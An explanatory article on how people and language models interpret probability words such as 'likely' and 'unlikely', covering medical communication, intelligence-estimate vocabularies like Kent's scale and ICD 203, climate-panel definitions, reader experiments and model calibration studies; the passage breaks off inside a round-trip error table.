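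Experts and the public can have different base rates in mind. Teigen describes a scale from a health authority on which any medical risk above 1% counts as "high". Students, and even doctors, thought "high risk" meant about 40–50%. A 1% chance of a serious complication may well be high compared with the risk from most treatments, but a patient can't tell from the word alone that this comparison is intended.

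Readers can give the same probability word a higher number when the outcome is more severe. Teigen attributes this partly to politeness, since a doctor may say that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when "probably" would be more accurate. Patients often allow for such understatement by raising their estimate, which makes it too high if the doctor meant the word literally.

Suppose a doctor says, "You will possibly get this side effect." Before hearing this, the patient thought the doctor's estimate was equally likely to be 20% or 60%. For dry mouth, the patient expects the doctor to say "possibly" 80% of the time if the estimate is 20%, but only 20% of the time if it is 60%, since the doctor would then usually say "probably". By Bayes' rule, the chance that the doctor means 20% is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. The patient's own estimate is therefore 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%. The same sentence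 about another side effect could produce a different estimate if the patient expected the doctor to use "possibly" differently.

The patient expects a tactful doctor to say "possibly" about permanent hearing loss just as often when the probability is 60% as when it is 20%. Hearing the word therefore doesn't help the patient tell which probability the doctor means, and the patient's estimate is 40%, midway between them.

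| Side effect | Chance of "possibly" if the doctor means 20% | Chance of "possibly" if the doctor means 60% | Patient's initial belief that the doctor means 60% | Patient's estimate after hearing "possibly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry mouth | 80% | 20% | 50% | 28% |
| Hearing loss | 80% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Hearing loss, known to be rare | 80% | 80% | 10% | 24% |

The last row adds a base rate. A patient who knows that drugs rarely cause hearing loss doubts from the start that the doctor means 60%, and so gives a lower estimate than for dry mouth. Severe events are often rare, so an experiment on severity has to compare events that people consider equally common, or the two effects could cancel out. The numbers in this example are invented. A doctor who said "20%" would avoid the problem in all three cases.

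### Negative wording

People read "unlikely" less consistently than "likely" when the words appear in a sentence. When Wintle and colleagues showed 924 people statements from American intelligence reports, their best estimates had a standard deviation of 20.7 points for "unlikely" and 13.0 for "likely".

Smithson and colleagues found a similar difference when they reanalysed the answers of 223 people who had read sentences from a climate report. Participants who saw no guide to the intended numbers put "very likely" at 81% on average and "very unlikely" at 35%. If they had treated the two phrases as mirror images, they would have put "very unlikely" at 19%.

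Some of the confusion probably came from double negatives. In one sentence, heat waves and other extremes were "very unlikely" *not* to continue becoming more frequent, and Smithson and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the probability word from that of the second negative.

The difference mostly disappears when people see the words on their own. In Kucharski's quiz, the standard deviations for "unlikely" and "likely" were 11.3 and 10.3 points, and the middle 80% of readings covered 25 points for both. When Wintle and colleagues asked about the words in isolation, "unlikely" averaged 22%, compared with 29% in the intelligence reports, while "likely" averaged 75% in isolation and 73% in the reports. So readers may have more trouble combining a negative word with a statement about an event than understanding the word itself. Writers can at least avoid adding a second negative.

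### Directionality

"A small chance" and "unlikely" can both mean 20%, but the first draws attention to the event happening and the second to it not happening. Teigen calls this difference directionality. The first kind of phrase is directionally positive and the second is negative, whether the event is good or bad, so "a risk of infection" is directionally positive.

Researchers can test a phrase's direction by asking people to add a reason. For example, people explain why a tennis player has "a chance" of winning by citing the player's own skill, but explain why a win is "uncertain" by citing the opponent's. Another test is to add "very", which raises the probability conveyed by "likely" and lowers the probability conveyed by "unlikely". A few phrases are mixed, such as "a small probability", which presents the event as possible but can also bring to mind reasons against it.

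Directionality explains why "some possibility" encouraged people to recommend Marianne's migraine treatment and "quite uncertain" discouraged them. It can also imply a trend. Teigen reports that people tend to call a 60% chance "probable" if it has risen from 30%, but "not certain" if it has fallen from 90%. A reader who sees "not certain" might therefore think the chance has fallen when it hasn't changed.

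The direction of a phrase affects how people combine forecasts. When two financial analysts both say that a profit is "rather likely", people conclude that it is "quite likely", but when both say it is "not completely certain", people think the combined chance is lower.

Numbers are more neutral than probability words. People who had to explain a 30% chance of success gave reasons for success about half the time. But adding "over" or "under" to a number can push readers toward one outcome. In another study, people who read that a glacier had an "over 30%" chance of shrinking to half its size mostly gave reasons why it would melt. Those who read "under 50%" mostly gave reasons why the melting would slow, although a 40% chance fits both descriptions.

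### Outcomes that never happen

The number people give for "unlikely" can be very different from the probability of the outcomes they call unlikely. In studies Teigen describes, people see a range of outcomes and choose one to complete a sentence. If batteries last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours in a test, people say that a battery "can" last 3.5 hours and choose the same figure as a "possible" duration, even if only 5–10% of the batteries last that long.

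For "unlikely" and "improbable", people typically choose an outcome outside the range. If sea level is expected to rise by 50–90 cm, they might call a rise of one metre "improbable". The probability of such an outcome is close to zero, but the median reading of "unlikely" in Kucharski's quiz was 20%. When the outcomes are amounts, people seem to use these words to mark a place on the scale, not a probability.

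The word "unlikely" could mislead someone planning a sea wall. A scientist might write that a sea-level rise of more than 80 cm is "unlikely", meaning a 20% chance, and the planner might conclude that 80 cm is higher than any rise the scientists expect. This misreading persists even when people see a graph of the probabilities or a numerical definition of the word. Teigen cites a recommendation to give the number first and the word afterwards, as in "a 20% chance, which is unlikely", though giving only the number would be simpler.

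### The preference paradox and the case for words

In 1990 the psychologists Ido Erev and Brent Cohen described a "communication preference paradox", in which speakers prefer to give probabilities in words but listeners prefer to receive numbers. Later work by Juanchich and Sirota, which Teigen cites, found that the preference for numbers is weaker when the probability is not precisely known.

Speakers' preferences can also change. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose members resisted adding numbers to their reports because the figures might look like scientific measurements, but got used to it during a trial from 2004 to 2011.

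A doctor can save time by saying that a patient is "likely" to have the flu instead of deciding between 65% and 75%, but the patient then has to guess what the doctor meant. Using words also saves no effort when the forecast is already a number. Words can also be harder to compare than numbers. It is clear that 45% is higher than 40%, but participants in Kucharski's quiz were split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" conveyed a higher probability.

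David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten have proposed that the precision of a statement should match the uncertainty of what it describes. That is sensible, and when the evidence is weak, a range such as "between 10% and 60%" would show how little the forecaster knows. Another argument for vague words is that they are more honest in such cases, but "likely" is equally vague whether it rests on a thousand days of records or on a hunch, so readers can't judge the evidence from it.

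Words might also help people who struggle with numbers, but Wintle and colleagues' results don't show that these readers understand words better. In groups that could see or look up the numerical definitions, more numerate participants came closer to the official meanings of the words, with a correlation of 0.25. This may only show that numerate people made better use of the definitions, but it is a reason to explain percentages clearly.

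Words are most useful when the speaker wants to convey more than a probability. A doctor can use a well-chosen phrase to soften bad news or encourage a patient to try a treatment. The doctor can also give the number and then the advice: "This treatment has about a 30% chance of helping, and I think it's worth trying." The patient can then disagree with the advice without misunderstanding the odds.

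## Fixed vocabularies in intelligence analysis and climate reports

An organisation that publishes many forecasts can define its probability words once, in a table, so readers don't have to guess what each writer means by "likely". Intelligence agencies and the United Nations' climate panel have both done this. In American intelligence, the idea came from a misunderstanding in 1951.

### Kent's "serious possibility"

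In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board behind the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planning staff had assumed much lower odds.

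Kent then put the same question to the other board members. Although they had agreed on the sentence, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, as Kent recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

Kent and another board member, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to set fixed meanings. They began with 11 phrases and gave each its own odds, but decided that neither the evidence nor the language could support such fine distinctions. They started again from the numbers and settled on five grades of probability.

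| Probability | Give or take | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 6 points | Almost certain |
| 75% | 12 points | Probable |
| 50% | 10 points | Chances about even |
| 30% | 10 points | Probably not |
| 7% | 5 points | Almost certainly not |

Chances of 12–20% and 60–63% fall between the grades. Kent reserved "possible", without an adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Readers would have had to learn that rule, because people disagree widely about what "possible" means.

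Kent also saw that a writer could follow the table and still mislead. A 30% chance of something important deserves attention, but calling it "improbable" suggests that readers can ignore it. Psychologists later studied this effect under the name "directionality".

Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss a carefully chosen shade of meaning. Kent admitted this ("I deplore it") and gave up on printing the table in every estimate.

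### The 1976 trial of percentages

Reports that give percentages don't need a table defining probability words. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), part of the Pentagon, began putting percentages in some of its reports. Analysts gave each judgement a percentage for its probability and a letter, A, B or C, for their confidence in the sources. The title of *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) comes from General Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director in May 1976 and thought that analysts could use numbers if weather forecasters could.

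The agency asked 750 readers for their opinion, and 128 (17%) replied. Most liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and extended the percentages to every major judgement in one of its main report series. The survey was weak support for these changes, because so few readers replied and enthusiasts may have been the most likely to do so. A 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence found little demand for numbers. Users seemed satisfied with "probably" and "likely", though according to the study these words meant different things to different readers.

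The percentages lasted until at least August 1977 and probably about two years longer. Marchio found no definitive explanation for their disappearance, but the officials who had pushed for them left in 1977, and congressional investigations, budget cuts and foreign crises took up the agencies' attention. Don Mathis, a DIA analyst at the time, also blamed poor training and inconsistent tracking of whether judgements proved accurate. Without consistent records, the agency couldn't check its analysts' calibration or give a good answer to anyone who doubted that the numbers were meaningful.

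### The official scales today

Interest in estimative language revived after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the mistaken judgements about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. From 2005, American national estimates included a box that ranked words from "remote" to "almost certainly" but gave no numbers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, added numbers in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive better known as ICD 203. Under ICD 203, analysts must choose from one of two sets of terms.

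| Probability | One set of terms | The other set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Neighbouring bands share an endpoint, so an 80% chance can be "likely" or "very likely", and the scale has no term for a risk below 1%. ODNI has since amended the directive to address its ombudsman and annual training, but has not changed the bands.

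In Britain, Defence Intelligence developed a "yardstick" in the early 2000s, and analysts across the government now use an updated form. The current guidance, *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), comes from the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) and divides the probability scale into seven ranges. An older version, which Ho and colleagues reproduce, had six terms with gaps between them. For example, no term covered 22%, because "unlikely" stopped at 20% and "realistic possibility" started at 25%.

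The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses overlapping ranges. "Likely" means above 66%, "very likely" above 90% and "virtually certain" above 99%, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". The official range for "likely" has a midpoint of 83%. But if writers switch to "very likely" above 90%, "likely" in practice means 66–90%, which has a midpoint of 78%, and a reader who relies on the official midpoint will estimate about five points too high.

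The same forecast can therefore get a different word from each organisation. The next table includes NATO's five-term scale, as Mandel and Irwin give it, and shows the narrowest climate-panel term that fits.

| Forecast probability | Kent | ICD 203 | Older British scale | NATO | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | None | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 30% | Probably not | Unlikely | Realistic possibility | Unlikely | Unlikely |
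| 58% | Chances about even | Likely | Likely | Even chance | More likely than not |
| 75% | Probable | Likely | Very likely | Likely | Likely |
| 92% | Almost certain | Very likely | Almost certain | Highly likely | Very likely |

If a British analyst had written "very likely" for 75%, an American colleague would have expected at least 80%. The public could have misread "realistic possibility" by more. The phrase covered 25–50% on the older British scale, but at least half of the participants in Kucharski's online quiz put it at 60% or more.

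### Likelihood and confidence level

ICD 203 also prescribes how analysts express uncertainty about the judgement itself. Likelihood describes the event, while a confidence level (high, moderate or low) describes the basis for the judgement, including the quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic. The directive prohibits putting both in the same sentence.

A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" might remember only "high" and "attack". Under the rule, the sentence would become "An attack is unlikely. We have high confidence in this judgement, because several independent sources agree."

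The rule followed complaints from senior readers. According to a 2019 National Intelligence University paper, which ODNI released in 2024, these readers asked what assessments meant when one sentence mixed the two scales. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts working on the president's daily briefing to keep the scales apart. ICD 203 made this a general rule two years later.

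Analysts remained confused too. All the agencies based confidence mainly on the quality of the sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that an enemy was deceiving them. Most reports seemed to use "moderate" confidence, which gives readers very little information.

One problem is that the same evidence affects both judgements. The 2019 paper gives the example of an analyst who writes that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow, but with low confidence. The paper calls this combination nonsensical, and arithmetic supports that view. Suppose low confidence means that the evidence only narrows the chance of invasion to between 40% and 100%. If every value in that range is equally plausible, the best single estimate is 70%, which is "likely". An estimate of 97% is reasonable only if most plausible values are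 close to 100%, and an analyst who can rule out the rest of the range already has good evidence. Low confidence fits much more easily with a probability near the middle of the scale.

In *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, Jackisch (2026) proposes combining the two judgements into one number. The analyst starts with the base rate and moves towards his or her own estimate, going further when confidence is higher. For example, if similar crises lead to war 10% of the time and the analyst's own estimate is 50%, low confidence might produce a forecast of 20% and high confidence 40%. This gives a decision-maker one usable probability but doesn't show how much new evidence might change it, which matters to anyone who can delay the decision.

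### Whether readers use the tables

Wintle and colleagues tested ICD 203 on 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia. Each participant read eight sentences from American intelligence reports, two each for "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". A control group saw only the words. Other participants could click a link to the table or hover over a phrase to see its range, and the rest saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". All participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant.

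The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, that range shared 10 percentage points with the official 5–20%. Together the two ranges spanned 19 points, from 1% to 20%, so the overlap was 10/19, or 53%.

| Format | Participants | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 236 | 32% | 59% |
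| Link to the table | 231 | 39% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 225 | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 232 | 66% | 82% |

Mandel and Irwin object that the overlap score penalises people for being precise, since someone who takes "even chance" to mean 45–55% scores only 50% against an official range of 40–60%. When they reanalysed the data with a measure that avoids this, agreement rose in every group, but the effect of the format was the same.

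Of the people with the link, 47% ever opened the table, and those who did used it for about two sentences in eight. A similar share of the hover group used that feature. Even among people who used these aids at least once, the average overlap was only 44% for the table and 49% for hovering. Many readers of official reports probably also skip definitions placed in a box or an appendix, since a busy reader has little reason to look there for the meaning of "likely".

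Printing the numerical range in brackets within the sentence worked much better, although 18% of best estimates still fell outside that range. Some participants may have given their own view of how likely the event was instead of what the writers meant.

David Budescu and colleagues had already found the same pattern with sentences from climate reports. In one experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, 21% of best estimates fell inside the official range when people had no table, 19% when they had one, and 30% when the numbers were in the sentence. On average, people put "unlikely" at 44% and "likely" at 54%, though the panel defines "unlikely" as below 33% and "likely" as above 66%. In another experiment, 27% of best estimates agreed with the definitions when participants had a link to the table, and 40% did when the sentence gave the numbers in brackets. Participants clicked the link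 only one time in eight. Budescu's team also found that brackets worked better in samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages.

Agreement was lower in the climate studies than with ICD 203, perhaps because the panel's ranges overlap. How the panel writes the ranges may also matter. Adam Harris and colleagues found that people's readings were less cautious, meaning further from 50%, when they saw both ends of a range, as in "66–100%", than when they saw "> 66%".

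None of these experiments included a group that saw numbers without words. Mandel and Irwin added one in their study of the imaginary forecast about displaced civilians, which used NATO's scale. Among people who had seen the full table, 40% of best estimates fell inside the official range when the forecast used only a word, compared with 69% when it used the word and the range and 69% when it used the range alone. So the numbers in brackets probably explain the improvement in the earlier experiments, and the words next to them may have added nothing.

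Adding a word to a numerical probability can even make readers' estimates less accurate. Mandel and Irwin cite a study in which people overestimated the risk of a cancer treatment's side effects when they read "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated it far more when they also read a word such as "common".

Part of the difference in the NATO experiment came from people who answered 50%. Of those who saw only words, 23% gave exactly that figure, compared with 3% of those who saw only the range. About one in nine of those who saw only words put their lowest, best and highest estimates all within a point of 50%, as if they couldn't turn the word into a number. The forecast was that "half" of the civilians would survive or die, which may have prompted some people to answer 50%, but the people who saw numbers read the same sentence and rarely made this mistake.

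### Definitions based on what people already mean

If readers won't learn an official vocabulary, an organisation could define its words to match how people already use them. Ho and colleagues did this for the climate panel, using the numbers that more than 300 Americans gave for four phrases. They averaged people's membership functions for each phrase and put the boundary between two phrases where the averaged curves crossed.

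| Phrase | Climate panel | Definition based on membership functions |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 0–15% |

They then tested the definitions on people in other countries. In Britain, 50% of best estimates fell inside the new ranges, compared with 27% inside the panel's own. In Australia, the figures were 45% and 25%.

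These results make the new definitions look better than they are. A wider band includes more answers, so a vocabulary with one word for everything from 0% to 100% would score perfectly but give readers no information. The new "very likely" is 25 percentage points wide instead of 10. The new "likely" starts at 40%, so scientists could use it for an event that probably won't happen. The vocabulary has only four phrases and none for an even chance, so those four had to cover the middle of the scale.

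The same method did well with intelligence analysts. Ho and colleagues derived ranges from the judgements of 34 Canadian analysts and tested those ranges on 27 British analysts. On average, 79% of the British judgements fell inside the new ranges, compared with 53% for the official American scale and 56% for the older British one. For most phrases, the British analysts' judgements were closer to the American definitions than to the British ones. The sample was small, but even these professionals didn't share the meanings that officials had chosen.

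The Canadian analysts also made little distinction between some of the words. The best-fitting probability averaged 82.9% for "very likely" and 83.5% for "almost certainly". ICD 203 puts these phrases in separate bands, but when an analyst writes "almost certainly" to mean 97%, even a colleague may read it as a lower probability.

### The cost of wide bands

Even a reader who has memorised the table can't recover the original forecast. Under ICD 203, 56% and 79% are both "likely", and the natural guess for either is the middle of the band, 67.5%. If the forecast p is right, this guess adds (0.675 − p)² to the reader's expected Brier score. That is 0.013 for both of these forecasts, and about 0.016 at the ends of the band. If forecasts are spread evenly over a band of width w, the average cost is w²/12:

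0.25²/12 ≈ 0.005

The loss averages about 0.003 across all seven bands. Readers' disagreement over the word "likely" caused a larger loss, about 0.011 in Kucharski's quiz. A table that everyone followed would therefore be a real improvement on undefined words, though numbers would avoid both losses.

Replacing numbers with words can also lead to a bad decision, even if it loses little accuracy on average. Suppose an embassy will evacuate its staff if the chance of an attack is above 70%. It should evacuate at 79% but not at 56%, yet the analyst would call an attack "likely" in both cases.

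This calculation assumes that the difference between 56% and 79% reflects something the forecaster knows. If the difference were only noise, rounding would do no harm and might even help. Friedman and colleagues tested this in 2018 with nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They rounded the forecasts to match common verbal scales, including the one for American analysts, and compared the scores with those of the original forecasts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the loss didn't depend on extreme probabilities. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters can usefully distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability, whereas people asked for probability words tend to produce only five or six.

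Some analysts want fewer bands. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he or she wrote or edited used the ICD 203 framework. The article proposes four categories, partly to end debates over whether something is "likely" or "very likely". Four equal bands would raise the average loss from rounding from 0.003 to 0.005. That might be worthwhile if more analysts used the scale, but they would still argue about cases near the boundaries. Percentages avoid this problem because an analyst torn between "likely" and "very likely" can write 80%.

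### Objections to numbers

The most common objection to using numbers is false precision. PHIA explains that British analysts use words because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look too exact. Several analysts in the DIA's trial had the same worry about putting a percentage on a hunch.

It is reasonable to worry that a number looks too precise, but that is a weak argument for using the official words instead. An analyst who follows ICD 203 has to decide whether a chance is above or below 55% before writing "likely", so the word hides a numerical judgement the analyst has already made. A range or a round figure can show that the judgement is rough. The Canadian unit that tried adding numbers to its reports used tenths, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Alan Barnes, who ran the trial, reported that the numbers made people pay more attention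 to the judgements.

Kent kept "possible" for cases where the evidence was too thin for any estimate. PHIA discourages "might happen" because the phrase implies a judgement without making clear what that judgement is. If an analyst has no idea, "we can't estimate the chance of this" is clearer than either term.

Politicians could also misuse numbers, but vague words are at least as easy to misuse. A minister might quote "a 70% chance" to make a guess sound scientific, or blame the agency when the event doesn't happen, and analysts might then shade their figures to protect themselves. With vague words, one official in 1951 could have cited "serious possibility" as a warning of war and another as a reason not to worry, and each could have found a board member who agreed. Vague words also make it easier for an agency to escape blame, and Mandel and Irwin note an earlier suggestion that forecasters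 like them partly for this reason. An agency that uses numbers can answer an unfair accusation by showing how often its past 70% forecasts came true, if it keeps records of them, which the DIA didn't do.

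## How language models translate between numbers and probability words

A language model can use an official table of probability words whenever it explains a forecast, if someone includes the table in its instructions. Without one, it relies on the meanings it learned from human writing, and people disagree about those. Researchers have tested models by giving them numbers to put into words and words to turn into numbers. In these tests the probability comes from somebody else, so the model's own estimate of how likely the event is shouldn't affect its answer, but sometimes it does.

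### From numbers to words

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* tests a language model that has to explain another program's forecast. A flood-prediction program, for example, might run 100 times and produce 100 slightly different estimates of the chance of a flood, such as 8%, 6% and 12%. The language model received a list like this and had to choose one phrase for how likely the flood was and another for how certain the prediction was.

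The researchers made up the forecasts, so they knew what each list should convey. They drew the estimates from Beta distributions, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Each curve has a mode, m, which is where it peaks and which served as the forecast probability. It also has a concentration, k, which works like the number of past cases behind the forecast, so a higher k means that the estimates cluster more tightly. In the usual notation for Beta distributions,

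α = m(k − 2) + 1 and β = (1 − m)(k − 2) + 1

Combining ten values of m, from 0.05 to 0.95, with ten values of k, from 50 to 950, gave 100 distributions. Nine models described each distribution in six scenarios (floods, cancer, a severe drug reaction, gambling, restaurant recommendations and hikes to see the northern lights). They chose from seven likelihood phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and seven certainty phrases, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The researchers repeated every test ten times at each of ten values of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

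GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, scored 0.96 out of 1 on likelihood. It chose the same phrase every time for a given value of m, and the randomness setting made almost no difference. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 0.78 and 0.70, and the other six models scored between 0.18 and 0.57. More randomness slightly raised most models' scores but made their answers less consistent.

GPT-5.4's phrases also came close to their published meanings. The researchers compared each forecast with the midpoint of the range that experts, including the UN climate panel, assign to the chosen phrase. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, and most of the other models by 24 to 41. Using only the climate panel's ranges, even the best phrase for each of the ten probabilities would be off by about 6 points, so GPT-5.4 had little room to improve. All nine models tended to choose phrases that overstated the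 likelihood, but GPT-5.4 did so by only about one point.

### What the score measures

The researchers call their score "calibration", but it measures whether a model puts its phrases in the right order. The calculation takes every pair of forecasts that received different phrases. A pair earns one point if the stronger phrase went with the higher number, half a point if the numbers were equal, and nothing if the order was wrong. The total, divided by the number of pairs, is then multiplied by a penalty for unused phrases:

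score = (points ÷ pairs) × log(phrases used) ÷ log(7)

Suppose a model calls a 15% chance "unlikely", a 55% chance "very likely" and an 85% chance "likely". Two of the three pairs are in the right order, which gives 0.67. The model used three phrases out of seven, so the penalty multiplies this by 0.56, and the final score is 0.38.

An earlier experiment shows why a penalty might be necessary. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 samples of data and asked it to complete a sentence about the next observation. In one question, 12 of 20 specimens had a height below 99, and GPT-4 had to choose how likely the next one was to be below 99, from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". It did better than chance on all four measures of consistency, but it tended to repeat the same answer through a series of questions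 that called for increasingly confident ones. It therefore scored well on a measure of whether its answers avoided moving in the wrong direction, and much lower on a stricter measure that didn't accept a single repeated answer.

However, the penalty makes middling scores hard to interpret. A model that used all seven phrases at random would score about 0.50, while one that used only three and put them in perfect order would score 0.56. Scores also depend on the list of phrases. When the researchers cut the likelihood list to five phrases, GPT-5.4's score fell to 0.79 and a small DeepSeek model's score rose from 0.18 to 0.39.

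A high score for order doesn't guarantee that readers will understand the forecast. A model that called a 35% chance "likely" and a 65% chance "very likely" could get a perfect score, but many readers would think the first event would probably happen. For GPT-5.4, the comparison with published meanings is therefore better evidence of reader understanding than the order score of 0.96.

### Describing second-order uncertainty

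Models did much worse at describing how firmly the probability was known. None scored above 0.40 on the certainty phrases, and most of their answers were phrases from the middle of the list, such as "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", whatever the value of k. GPT-5.4 always gave the same answer for the same forecast, but scored only 0.37.

The researchers suspected that a list of 100 raw estimates was too hard to summarise, so they gave the models m and k directly. No model improved on either task, and the researchers concluded that the difficulty lies in choosing the words rather than working out the statistics.

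Some of the difficulty may come from the scoring, which treated k as the right answer even though the visible spread of the estimates also depends on m. The standard deviation of the estimates is 3.5 percentage points when m is 0.05 and k is 50, but 4.0 points when m is 0.45 and k is 150, even though k is higher. A model that called the first forecast more certain would be right about the spread but would score lower. Scores rose noticeably when the researchers used the variance, the square of the standard deviation, instead of k.

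| Model | Likelihood | Uncertainty, scored by k | Uncertainty, scored by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

The forecasts were also all fairly precise, with standard deviations from about 0.7 to 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" would have been an odd description of any of them. A sensible writer might have used only the three phrases on the certain side of the list, and the penalty would then have limited the score to 0.56. Each prompt also showed only one forecast, so a model told that k was 50 could not have known that this was the lowest value in the experiment.

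Still, people who rely on a forecast would want to know whether its spread was 0.7 points or 7, and the models' phrases mostly didn't show this. A model could show the spread by giving a range. For a forecast of 35%, it could write "most estimates fall between 22% and 49%" when k is 50, and "between 32% and 38%" when k is 950.

The experiment didn't allow that answer, because the models could only pick phrases from a list. This made the answers easy to compare, but a chatbot normally writes whole sentences and can repeat the number or avoid the question. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a 2025 study by Nicholas Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain a medical probability when the condition was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A forced choice can't reveal this problem, which may affect the patients who most need an explanation.

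### From words to numbers

A model also has to interpret other people's probability words, for example when it summarises a report that calls an attack "unlikely". Tang and colleagues compared the numbers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave for 17 words and phrases with the answers of 123 people. GPT-4's answers matched people's on "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but differed significantly on 12 of the 17. Its medians for "likely" and "unlikely" were 15 and 10 points away from people's, respectively. Its numbers for "we doubt" also differed by 40 points between English and Chinese.

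*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* repeated the comparison in 2026 with 19 models and 11 words, using the averages that Mosteller and Youtz had collected from 20 studies of people. Each model rated each word ten times on a scale from 0 to 100. As a group, the models put the words in the same order as people did, and their ratings nearly always agreed with people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

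For most of the other words, the models' numbers were higher than people's. The biggest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in how models describe their own answers, where "possible" stands for more confidence than people would infer from it.

The study's figures for pairs of opposites indicate roughly how large the shift is for other words. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' add up to about 95.7, so the models' readings were about (95.7 − 85)/2 = 5.4 points higher on average. The same calculation gives 3.6 points for "probable" and "improbable", and 1.4 points for "very likely" and "very unlikely". The shift seemed slightly larger for negative words, but the difference was only about two points and could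 be due to chance.

When the models had to explain their answers, each model's ratings usually varied less between attempts, but the upward shift remained. Explanations also led to some strange mistakes. When asked about "almost certain", gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, sometimes estimated how likely anyone was to type the exact text of the question, and answered 1%.

### When "unlikely" means different things to a model and a reader

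Suppose a hospital's software estimates a 25% chance that a drug will cause nausea, and a language model has to tell the patient. The model uses "unlikely" to mean 25%, so it writes "nausea is unlikely", but the patient takes "unlikely" to mean 20%. If the patient would refuse the drug at any risk above 22%, the wording leads them to accept a drug they would have refused, even though the software's estimate and the model's choice of word were both reasonable.

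On average, the mismatch is less serious than this suggests. For "unlikely", a gap of 5 points adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the patient's expected Brier score. Disagreement among readers about the word adds about five times as much, judging by the spread of answers in Kucharski's quiz, so teaching models its average human meaning would fix only the smaller problem. The mismatch is worse for "possible", where a gap of 14 points adds about 0.02 before counting any disagreement among readers.

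The error reverses when the model converts words into numbers. If a doctor writes "unlikely" to mean 20% and a model enters it in a database as 25%, the record overstates the risk. If a hospital used a model for both conversions, its patients could underestimate a risk that its records overstate.

### The round-trip test

A model may read "unlikely" as one probability but choose a different word to describe that probability. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tested for this by giving a model a number from 0 to 100 and asking for a word or short phrase that described it as a probability. In a separate query, the model converted its own phrase back to a number. The round-trip error is the distance between the first number and the last. If a model turns 43% into "fairly likely" and then reads "fairly likely" as 60%, the error is 17 points.

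Some error is unavoidable, because a model has only so many phrases. Suppose that its phrases lead back to just k different numbers. (This k has nothing to do with the concentration of a Beta distribution.) The best the model can do is to divide the scale into k equal bins and always return the middle of the right one. Each bin is 100/k wide, so a number can be anywhere from 0 to 50/k away from the middle. If the starting numbers are spread evenly, the average distance is half the maximum:

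½ × 50/k = 25/k

With four bins, the model would return 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 or 87.5, and its average error would be 6.25 points. With one bin, it would return 50 every time, and its average error would be 25 points. A model with an average error above 25 points therefore does worse than one that returns 50 whatever the number is.

| Model | Different numbers returned, k | Lowest possible error, 25/k | Average error |
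|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

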